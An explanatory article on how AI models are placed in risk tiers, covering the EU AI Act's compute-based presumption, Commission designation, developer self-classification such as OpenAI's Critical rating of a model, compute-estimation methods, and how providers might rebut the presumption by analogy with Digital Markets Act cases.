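# Who decides an AI model's risk tier: designation, self-classification and rebuttal

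## What is a risk tier for an AI model, and who can assign one?

A risk tier is a class of AI models subject to the same safety duties or limits. Governments and AI companies both assign models to tiers, often on different grounds. Under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, a model is presumed to belong to the upper class once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (the European Commission's *Article 51* page has the current wording). GPT-6 Astra, which the American company OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, almost certainly exceeds that threshold. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" under its own safety policy because of what the model can do. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can discover flaws that nobody knew about in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them. It needs suitable tools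 and access to do this, but no person has to direct it step by step.

The EU presumption depends only on a count of the operations used to train Astra, which OpenAI could have estimated before training began. Assigning the Critical level required somebody to test the model and judge the results.

Both placements concern a model. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out the Act's four better-known levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, which apply to AI systems. A system's level depends on what people use it for, so software that sorts job applications is high-risk whichever model runs inside it. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft, and a model with systemic risk to a powerful jet engine that could go into many machines, civilian or military.

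### The basic terms

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Large language models such as Astra are the usual example. Because competence at many tasks is hard to check, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the rough criterion that a model was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. What a model can actually do overrides this criterion, so a model that can only transcribe speech or only play chess falls outside the definition even at 10^24 operations. Under the Act, a model's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name.

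Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. During training a computer runs large amounts of data through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a sense of the scale with the Nvidia A100, a processor for AI work that can perform 312 trillion such operations a second. Over a week of 604,800 seconds, that comes to

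312 × 10^12 × 604,800 ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

Reaching 10^25 would therefore take about 53,000 of these processors for a week, or about 1,000 for a year, and more in practice because processors rarely sustain their rated speed. Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet, reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 processors. If so, even A100s running at half their rated speed would have passed 10^25 in about a week. That is a single press report, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, puts even OpenAI's older GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2.1 × 10^25.

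A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. For instance, testers might assess hacking ability by giving the model a program with a flaw and seeing whether it finds the flaw and writes a working attack. Safeguards are measures that keep a model's abilities from causing harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use or restricting access.

A developer's safety framework is a published policy that connects the tests to the safeguards by naming dangerous levels of capability and the protections each level requires. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. When the company releases a model, it also publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and classification. System cards can change after release. OpenAI (2026) added a note to Astra's card on 22 September about updated alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as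 its makers intend), and a week later it added an appendix on a new line of agents that run on Astra.

Most of a model's parameters are weights, and people in the field use the two words almost interchangeably. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or publish them for anyone to download, run and modify, in which case the model has open weights.

### What hangs on the tier

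Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU has some duties, including a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. In its summary for Astra, OpenAI ticks the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). Providers of models in the upper class, which the Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", have heavier duties. According to the European Commission, they must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

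A company's own classification can have equally concrete consequences. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the Critical level brought stricter isolation of Astra, encryption of its checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and monitoring of its tool use. The tier also affected customers, as OpenAI announced that it would at first limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers, then widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic, a rival developer, restricted its Claude Mythos model to partners it had vetted.

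A tier can also determine whether a developer may publish a model's weights. The AI Act does not ban open weights in the systemic-risk tier, but providers of open-source models lose exemptions there. A company framework can effectively rule out publication without mentioning it if it requires safeguards such as encrypted checkpoints or a list of vetted customers, because these offer no protection once anyone can download the model.

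### Three ways to assign a tier

A model can be assigned to a risk tier by an automatic rule, a public authority or its developer.

An automatic rule ties the tier to a measurable fact. Under the AI Act, the duties begin as soon as the model meets the condition, and no official has to act first. Heim and Koessler think compute suits this purpose well because developers can estimate it with little effort before training starts. Developers also gain little by dodging the threshold, since a model trained with less compute will generally be less capable. Outsiders, such as the companies that rent out processors, could verify the figure without learning the developer's secrets.

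For now, the developer holds the compute figure and outsiders often have to guess. In about mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but for many of them it had to infer the compute from benchmark scores. When tested on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B above the threshold, at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, when the true figure was below it, at 7.9 × 10^24. Epoch believed another 22 models were below the threshold but could not confidently rule them out. An outsider could use these estimates to raise suspicion about a model near the threshold, but could prove very little.

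The EU rule puts the burden of proof on the provider, which must notify the Commission and, if it thinks its model is an exception, produce the evidence. Only the provider can use the procedure for contesting the presumption.

Designation is a public authority's decision to place a particular model in a tier. In the EU that authority is the Commission, whose AI Office handles most of the work on general-purpose models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The burden is on the Commission to show, using criteria in an annex to the AI Act, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those that define the tier.

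The provider holds much of the information the Commission needs to make that case, so the Commission has powers to request it. In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set on safety, security and outside evaluation, and another to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask the Commission to reassess it, but must first wait six months under the text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page.

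Others can prompt an inquiry by reporting concerns to the Commission, but they have no right to contest the tier. The Commission has opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. For example, an engineer who believes her employer understated its compute can report it.

Under self-classification, the developer assigns the tier itself. It writes the thresholds, chooses the tests and interprets the results, and it has the best information about the model. Its own policy, which it can rewrite, determines how much proof it needs and whether doubt counts for or against the higher tier. Staff can object internally. Outside critics can publish their disagreement, but the developer doesn't have to respond unless a law requires it to.

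These methods overlap more than their descriptions suggest, since even the EU's automatic rule starts from a provider's count of its own compute. In an open letter of autumn 2026, the non-profits The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, along with two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, argued that the EU AI Act's most demanding obligations depend on providers' self-declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

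Heim and Koessler argue that compute should serve as a first filter for models that deserve a regulator's attention, and that capability evaluations should then help determine the safeguards. On this view, Astra's two placements are compatible, because the Commission can decide to look at the model based on its compute while OpenAI chooses safeguards based on the tests.

The table compares the two EU routes with company frameworks and with the US state laws, mainly those of California and New York, that require large developers to publish their own safety frameworks.

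| Regime | Who decides | On what evidence | How to contest the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: presumption | Nobody; the tier follows from the compute | The provider's estimate of training compute | The provider sends arguments with its notification, and the Commission accepts or rejects them |
| EU AI Act: designation | The Commission | Criteria in an annex to the Act, applied to information about the model | The provider requests a reassessment after six months |
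| Company frameworks | The developer | Its own capability evaluations and judgement | No formal route for outsiders |
| US state laws | The statute picks out the developers; each developer classifies its models | Compute and company revenue for coverage; the developer's own assessments for risk | The state's attorney general can sue over breaches of the law |

### Two kinds of error

A model's tier can be too low or too high. If it is too low, the model reaches the public with weaker tests and safeguards than its abilities call for. Most of the harm then falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as patients at a hospital whose network an attacker broke into with the model's help. The developer may later face fines or lawsuits, but only if someone can trace the harm to the model.

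A tier that is too high causes the developer extra compliance work, delays and lost sales. It also hurts customers. In Astra's case, these include security teams that want to use the abilities OpenAI has restricted to find and repair flaws before an attacker does. Smaller firms may be hurt most. Heim and Koessler point out that as computing gets cheaper and training more efficient, a fixed threshold will cover more developers with modest resources, and regulators will have to spend more to supervise them all.

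The EU may already be moving towards this second error. When writing the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be in the systemic-risk tier. The 33 models on Epoch's list came from twelve developers, which is near the top of that range, and the list is more than a year old. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page, the drafters also doubted that the 10^25 line would stay appropriate for long.

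It matters who classifies a model because a tier that is too high harms different people than one that is too low. The developer is hurt immediately by a high tier, while the harm from a low one is spread across the public, so developers who classify their own models will probably err on the low side. Astra is some evidence against this, because OpenAI gave it a higher cyber rating than any of its earlier models and accepted limits on what it could sell. But the evidence is weak, since a Critical rating also helps market the model as powerful. Mondaq notes that until recently developers typically restricted their best models for commercial reasons, and outsiders can't easily tell that motive from caution. A regulator probably errs on the high side, since it is blamed for harm it fails to prevent and loses little when a product is delayed.

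A tier that is too high is also easier to correct than one that is too low. A company can loosen its safeguards when better tests come in, and the Commission can lift a designation. Heim and Koessler accept precautionary measures based on compute partly on the condition that developers can drop them if they prove unnecessary. If the tier was too low, the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw access while the model stays on its servers, but that doesn't undo harm already done. Once the developer has published the weights, raising the tier doesn't recall the copies.

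## When does a model enter the EU's systemic-risk tier?

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model enters the systemic-risk tier if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it under Annex XIII. Designation takes effect when the provider learns of it. High-impact capabilities put a model in the tier without any decision, so the provider has to work out for itself whether its model has them.

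The definition alone is little help with this, because the most advanced models keep improving and the Commission does not read "most advanced models" as a fixed level of ability. The European Commission's text of Article 51 calls for suitable technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), but names no benchmark and sets no passing score. The only figure it gives is 10^25 FLOP, above which a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

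The Commission can add benchmarks or change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that adjusts details of a statute without a new vote on the whole statute. It does not appear to have adopted one, since the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the 10^25 threshold and no benchmarks. There has been some groundwork. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) describes six reports from the Commission's own research centre, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. But Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update in April 2026.

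The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how the Commission applies the article. Under the guidelines, without a delegated act, a provider must notify the Commission in only two cases. The first is when its model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, or will pass it. The second is when a company modifies another company's model that already has high-impact capabilities, and the changes are so heavy that it becomes the provider of the modified model.

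The notification duty is narrower in the Commission's guidelines than in the Act. Article 52 requires notification of any model with high-impact capabilities, however little compute went into it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and it matches the best models on every well-known benchmark. The model is in the tier under the wording of Article 51, but on the Commission's reading the developer doesn't have to report it, and the Commission would need to find the model and designate it. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer below the compute threshold probably risks little by not reporting its model.

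### The duty to notify the Commission

A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once its model meets the threshold or the provider knows that it will. The provider usually knows before the model meets the threshold. According to Recital 112 in the Act's preamble (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the computing in advance, so they can know the total before training ends.

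The European Commission expects providers to estimate total compute before they start the large pre-training run, which uses a huge body of data to give a model its general abilities. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks begin. If it is below, the provider must track its actual and expected compute use throughout development so that it notices when the total is going to pass the threshold.

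The notification must state the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains that providers file the notification through a secure platform called EU SEND. The provider's duties still apply if it contests the presumption at the same time. If a provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of the models in the tier, while protecting trade secrets.

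The duty concerns models that a developer intends to place on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. The Commission counts downloads, apps and paid access over the internet as placing a model on the market, along with purely internal use that is essential to a service for outsiders or affects people's rights in the EU. A bank that trained its own large model and used it only to decide on loans could therefore be a provider, even if no customer used the model directly.

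### What counts as training compute

The threshold applies to cumulative compute. The European Commission's general rule is that a provider should count all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pre-training and any fine-tuning (further training on a smaller or more specialised dataset). If the provider starts from an existing model's weights or merges several models, it also has to count the compute that went into those models.

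The compute count also includes compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by a model, unless that material is publicly accessible. Discarded material counts too. If a developer has a model write 100 practice problems and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, since it needed all of them to find the ten.

Compute used for testing doesn't count toward a model's training compute, because testing does nothing to improve the model. Experiments that only inform researchers don't count either. Providers can also leave out the compute used to train auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores another model's answers during training.

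The most consequential exclusion concerns distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the parent). The student's compute total excludes the compute used to train the parent. A student can therefore gain much of a compute-intensive parent's ability while its own total stays low, so a model could plausibly reach the frontier with 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Only compute that directly updates the model's parameters counts toward the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose at all.

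### Two ways to estimate it

The guidelines' annex describes a hardware-based method and an architecture-based one, and providers may use any other that they judge accurate to within 30%.

The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of processors, L is the time they run in seconds, H is the peak speed of each in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that peak they achieve. The European Commission gives the example of a language model trained for 370,000 processor-hours on Nvidia H100s. Each H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second, so at 50% utilisation training uses about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

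Near the threshold, whether a model enters the tier can depend heavily on utilisation (U). If a developer runs 9,000 H100s for 25 days, it uses about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 50% utilisation and about 1.06 × 10^25 at 55%. Before the run, the developer has to forecast utilisation, and two engineers' forecasts could easily differ by five percentage points. The developer can measure it once training is under way, which is one reason the Commission wants providers to keep monitoring. A developer can't lower its total by training with less precise arithmetic, because every operation counts the same whatever its precision.

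The architecture-based method starts from the model. For each token, the computer runs a forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) and the backward pass about four. For a large language model of the usual kind, this gives

C ≈ 6 × P × D

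where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The guidelines give this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only some of them at a time. For those, P should be the number of active parameters, because the underlying rule is to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each.

The compute used to generate synthetic data can be calculated the same way, but it includes only forward passes. If a parent model with 500 billion active parameters generates 2 trillion tokens of private training text, the student's developer has to count 2 × (500 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold, before adding the compute for the student's own training.

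Under the 30% margin, a provider that estimates 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25 without having to notify the Commission. The Commission asks providers to document their assumptions and uncertainty, but it routinely sees this documentation only from those whose estimates exceed the threshold. A provider just below the threshold sends no notification, so the Commission would have to ask for its calculation.

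### On which day does the duty arise?

Suppose a company plans a language model with 30 billion active parameters and wants to pre-train it on 36 trillion tokens. The architecture-based formula gives

6 × (30 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) = 6.48 × 10^24 FLOP,

or about 6.5 × 10^24, which is well below the threshold. The company then spends another 5 × 10^24 FLOP on later training, to make the model better at mathematics and programming. The total is now 1.148 × 10^25, which the company would report as 1.1 × 10^25.

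If the company planned both stages from the start, it knew the total before training began. For example, if its board approved the whole budget on 1 March and pre-training was due to start on 1 April, the duty to notify arose on 1 March and the company had until 15 March to do so, before the model existed.

If the board approved only pre-training in March and decided on the later stage on 1 September, the duty to notify arose on 1 September and the deadline was 15 September. A company that adds training in small steps, without a fixed plan, has to notify within two weeks of the day it can reasonably foresee crossing the threshold or the day it crosses it, whichever is earlier.

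The model itself enters the tier later. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider whose objections fail has the heavier duties from the moment the model meets the compute threshold. In the example, the company reaches 10^25 FLOP about 70% of the way through the later stage, after using 3.52 × 10^24 of that stage's 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the stage runs at a steady rate for 50 days, the model enters the tier on the 36th day, possibly months before release.

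### New versions of the same model

The company in the example could not avoid this by renaming the model after pre-training and calling the later stage a separate project. In its guidelines, the European Commission regards a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run. Anything the same provider, or another company acting on its behalf, does to the model after that run counts as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release.

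The Commission's reason is that developers merge weights, compress models and train them further in overlapping steps, so it is often unclear where one model ends and another begins. A provider would also have to redo its paperwork with each update if every version counted as a new model. Under the rule, compute adds up across versions, so a model that was below the threshold at release can enter the tier a year later through an update.

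A new large pre-training run starts a new model, with a new compute count. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that blur a model's boundaries, and its annex allows for parent and student to be either the same model or different ones. If a provider's large model is already in the tier, a small distilled version that is legally the same model is in the tier too, while one that counts as a new model may stay out because its own compute is modest.

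### Models modified by another company

A company that modifies someone else's model, which the European Commission calls a downstream modifier, becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The threshold is relative because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute with a bigger model.

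If a modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, it uses a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original is in the systemic-risk tier, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise.

| Original model's compute | Compute for the modification | One-third threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 | The modifier does not become a provider |
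| 2.4 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 | The modifier becomes the provider of a model in the systemic-risk tier |
| 2.4 × 10^25, unknown to the modifier | 5 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | The modifier becomes the provider of a model in the systemic-risk tier |
| 6.5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 | The modifier becomes a provider, and the total of about 1.1 × 10^25 puts its model in the tier |

In the second and third cases, the modified model is in the tier because the original was. The modifier must notify the Commission and meet the heavier duties, since the Commission thinks the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. For the ordinary duties, the modifier only has to document its own changes and the data it used for them.

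The first and third cases differ only in what the modifier knows. An original model that is in the tier because of its compute was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so a third of its actual compute is always higher than the fallback figure. A provider that keeps its compute secret can therefore cause its customers to take on duties they would not otherwise have.

The one-third rule also leaves a gap when the original model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP to train. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24, so another company could use up to 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it without becoming a provider under the rule. But anything over 2.1 × 10^24 would take the total past the presumption's threshold of 10^25. Between those two figures, it is unclear whether anyone has to notify the Commission. The one-third criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat the modifier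 as the provider, though the modifier would have had little warning.

When the Commission wrote the guidelines, it expected few modifications to reach a third of the original model's compute, and it described the rule as mainly for the future. A customer that fine-tunes a model through the original provider's service may not count as the modifier. Control of the weights is an important factor, and the original provider usually keeps it in that arrangement.

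### When the duties apply

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Since that date, the Commission has also been able to designate models and to accept or reject providers' arguments. Providers that were already training a model above the threshold and planned to release it after 2 August had until 16 August to notify the Commission.

The European Commission could not punish anyone until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change that date, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

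Providers that placed models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance. They don't have to retrain a model if that is impossible or would be disproportionately burdensome, but they must disclose and justify the gap in compliance.

The European Commission applies the later compliance date, August 2027, to an older model throughout its lifecycle. Because updates by the same provider belong to the same model, a company that released a model in June 2025 and has improved it every few months since can wait until then to comply, even if the current version is far more capable than the first. A competitor that started a new pre-training run in September 2025 and placed the result on the EU market has had to comply from the start.

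## How can a provider rebut the EU presumption?

A provider that notifies the Commission of a model can argue in the same notification that the model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk tier. Under Article 52(2) of the AI Act, it has to show that the model, although it meets the condition for the tier, exceptionally presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments aren't sufficiently substantiated and the provider hasn't shown that the model presents no systemic risks, Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject them, and the model stays in the tier.

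The notification is due within two weeks, often before training starts, so the provider may have to argue about a model that doesn't exist yet. The European Commission's guidelines therefore allow forecasts. The Commission wants whatever the provider knows at that point about the model's actual or expected capabilities, including benchmark scores. It also strongly advises providers to add anything else that bears on capability, such as the number of parameters, the selection of training data, the tools the model will use and its context length (how much text it can take in at once).

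Before the Commission rejects the arguments, it must send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply. The provider can also see the Commission's file, apart from confidential material. The Commission gives reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision.

A provider can argue that the presumption is wrong for its model because the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or it can concede the capabilities and argue that the model still presents no systemic risk. The first argument is much more promising because the Commission has ruled out the most obvious version of the second.

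It is unclear whether any provider has tried to rebut the presumption. The guidelines and the European Commission's page on Article 52 mention no rebuttals filed or decided. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models in the tier, but not its decisions on rebuttals, so a provider could win without outsiders hearing of it. The best evidence on how the Commission and the courts might handle a rebuttal comes from another EU law with very similar wording.

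### How much proof is enough?

The guidelines put the burden of proof on the provider. When a provider denies that its model has high-impact capabilities, the Commission will ask whether the provider's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The word "manifestly" isn't in Article 52. The Commission seems to have taken it from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law that puts special duties on the largest digital platforms. The guidelines' sentence on the burden of proof also follows a recital of the DMA almost word for word.

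The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper once it passes thresholds for size, users and how many years it has had those users. The user threshold is 45 million people a month and 10,000 businesses a year in the EU. The company can send counter-arguments with its notification. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* explains that the Commission can then accept or reject them outright, or open a market investigation to examine them.

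The Commission rejected outright the rebuttal from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 and argued, among other things, that its EU revenue was below the DMA's €7.5 billion threshold, that its market value came mainly from China, and that TikTok's users also used other social networks. The Commission sent its preliminary view on 26 July, received ByteDance's reply a week later and designated the company on 5 September.

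ByteDance sued and lost. The General Court (2024), which hears such cases first, held that a company's arguments must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question. ByteDance had argued that doubts, or evidence that looks convincing at first sight, should be enough to make the Commission investigate. The court thought this standard too low for a law that uses the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly". But it also said the Commission would go too far by demanding evidence that conclusively disproved the presumption.

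The court was more generous about the kind of evidence allowed, letting a company rely on arguments that aren't expressed in figures as long as they relate directly to the presumption. If the Commission follows the same approach under the AI Act, a provider could use a description of its training data or its model's design even without a test score.

The court also held that the Commission was wrong to call ByteDance's low EU revenue irrelevant, since low revenue could help show that the company's market value overstated its presence in Europe. This mistake didn't change the result, because ByteDance hadn't shown, for instance, that cultural or regulatory barriers stopped it from using its wealth from China to expand in the EU. The court noted that people commonly use several social networks, so the fact that TikTok's users did too was weak evidence about TikTok in particular.

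ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. According to Crofts (2026), in *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*, the company argued that it only had to call its gatekeeper status into question, not disprove it. On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi, the court's adviser in the case, recommended dismissing the appeal. The judges don't have to follow such recommendations but do in about four cases out of five, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*. Biondi kept the General Court's standard, which he restated as requiring compelling arguments with no weakness that is easy to find (Schrepel, 2026, *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*). Biondi also thinks the Commission must investigate when a company meets this standard, even though the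 DMA uses only the word "may".

Other companies have succeeded. In 2023 the Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its web browser without an investigation. It opened investigations into Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing search engine, Edge browser and Microsoft Advertising. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission closes market investigations on Microsoft’s and Apple’s services* reports that it closed all four in February 2024 without designating the services. Wolters Kluwer notes that every service that went through an investigation avoided designation.

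Bing is probably the closest parallel to an AI model that passes 10^25 FLOP but is far behind the leaders. It had enough users to pass the DMA's threshold, but Silicon Republic reports that Microsoft pointed to Bing's small share of the search market compared with Google's. The provider of such a model would make the same kind of argument.

### How far does the comparison hold?

The main difference from the DMA is that the AI Act has no investigation stage. A company that makes a plausible case under the DMA gets several more months to prove it, while an AI provider's arguments are either accepted or rejected. This makes it unclear how much an AI provider has to prove. Under the guidelines, its arguments need only manifestly call the presumption into question, which is the DMA's test for opening an investigation. But Article 52 of the AI Act refers to arguments that "demonstrate" the absence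 of systemic risks. If the Commission applies the guidelines as written, an AI provider could leave the tier with a case that would only lead to an investigation under the DMA. If it insists on the wording of the Act, the provider has to prove its full case in its initial submission.

Proving everything at once is harder for an AI provider than for a company under the DMA, because the provider's evidence is less certain. The DMA's thresholds concern revenue and user numbers from past years, which a company can look up in its own records. An AI provider that notifies before training has only forecasts. Wolters Kluwer finds it reasonable that a company can't anticipate how much evidence it will need in a single exchange with the Commission. Anticipating this is even harder for an AI provider that has two weeks to write about a model it hasn't trained.

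A provider may also be unable to add evidence after its notification. According to Schrepel, Biondi reads the DMA as requiring companies to submit all their rebuttal material with the notification. Under Article 52(2) of the AI Act, providers also present their arguments with the notification. If the courts read that article as strictly, a provider that receives a draft rejection could criticise the Commission's reasoning but perhaps not add the results of tests it has run since. The Commission could make this less strict by using its power to request information to ask for the new results.

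### A model behind the frontier

Suppose a European company plans a language model with 100 billion parameters, all of them active on every token, and wants to train it on 21.7 trillion tokens, many of them in the EU's smaller languages. The architecture-based formula gives

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (21.7 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The company expects to release the model in nine months and thinks that it will score well below the leading models.

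Its best evidence would be a scaling analysis, which the guidelines mention as a basis for forecasts. The company trains some small models on the same mix of data, tests them and extends the trend. Say that on a benchmark of hard science questions, models trained with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP score 28%, 40% and 52%. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points. From 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 is a factor of 13, or 1.11 tenfold steps, so the forecast is

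52 + 12 × 1.11 ≈ 65%.

If the leading models score 90%, the gap is 25 points. The company could add that its forecasts for earlier models were never off by more than five points.

The Commission would probably object that the forecast covers only the large pre-training run. Later training and access to tools often improve a model substantially, which is presumably why the guidelines include questions about training techniques and tool use. So the company needs a forecast for the finished product. If the same later training added 10 points to its previous model, the company should tell the Commission to expect about 75% rather than 65%, which makes its case weaker but leaves no obvious flaw.

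One benchmark is also too few, because the Act doesn't say whether a model has to match the leaders in general or whether matching them in one field is enough. A company that left out hacking or biology would leave open how well its model does there. Benchmarks on which nearly every model scores close to the maximum don't help either, since they can't show that the company's model is behind the leaders.

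The model exceeds the compute threshold by only 30%, which helps the company's case because the guidelines take into account how far a model exceeds it. By comparison, TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022, almost three times the DMA's threshold. If the company suspects that its real total is below 10^25, it should improve its estimate before it notifies, because the rebuttal is about what the model can do.

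Several other arguments would probably fail:

- The company could say that 10^25 is an outdated threshold. That is a complaint about the rule and has nothing to do with this model. Mondaq's *First DMA Ruling* reports that the General Court let the Commission disregard ByteDance's arguments about the DMA's policy objectives.
- It could point to the benefits of a model that works well in Estonian or Maltese. The DMA's preamble tells the Commission to discard arguments about efficiency, and a model can be useful and dangerous at the same time.
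- It could point out that the model sometimes invents facts. The leading models do that too, so the flaw doesn't show that this one is behind them.

On these facts the company should probably win, though the Commission has never said how large a gap has to be.

Its case becomes safer as the frontier advances. The guidelines compare the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, and the leaders will probably have improved by the time this one is released. A company that forecasts 89% is in a worse position. Its model may well be behind the frontier on release, but it would match the leaders at the time of notification, and the company can't postpone the notification until they pull ahead. If progress stalls, the comparison becomes hard to make because, as Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, it is no longer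 clear which models count as the most advanced.

### Can a frontier model present no systemic risk?

A provider that concedes that its model has high-impact capabilities has to base its rebuttal on the Act's definition of systemic risk. Under that definition, the risk must be specific to those capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, for example through the products that other companies build on the model.

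The provider could try to show that one of these elements is missing. For example, a company might train a model as capable as the leading ones, use it only for its own services and let nobody else build on it. It could then argue that the risk can't spread through other companies' products. The guidelines don't say whether this would work. Their only example is of an argument that fails. A provider can't rely on mitigations, whether in place or only planned.

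A provider can't leave the tier by training its model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its users or selling access only to vetted customers. The European Commission says such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. These measures count towards that duty.

The best defence of this rule is that the alternative would be circular. Providers in the tier must test their safeguards, keep them up to date and report serious incidents. If good safeguards took a model out of the tier, its provider would no longer have to do any of this. A provider can also weaken its safeguards quickly, for instance by loosening a filter, and safeguards that are only planned may never work as intended.

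The best objection builds on a hypothetical from Hacker and colleagues, in which a model is among the most advanced but has near-perfect guardrails, so it doesn't truly exhibit systemic risk. Evidence about those guardrails seems directly relevant to whether the model presents systemic risks, which is the test in Article 52(2). If the Commission excludes all mitigations, a provider may have very little left to argue. The General Court refused to interpret the DMA's preamble in a way that would have made one of the DMA's presumptions impossible to rebut in practice. A provider could ask the court to protect Article 52(2) in the same way.

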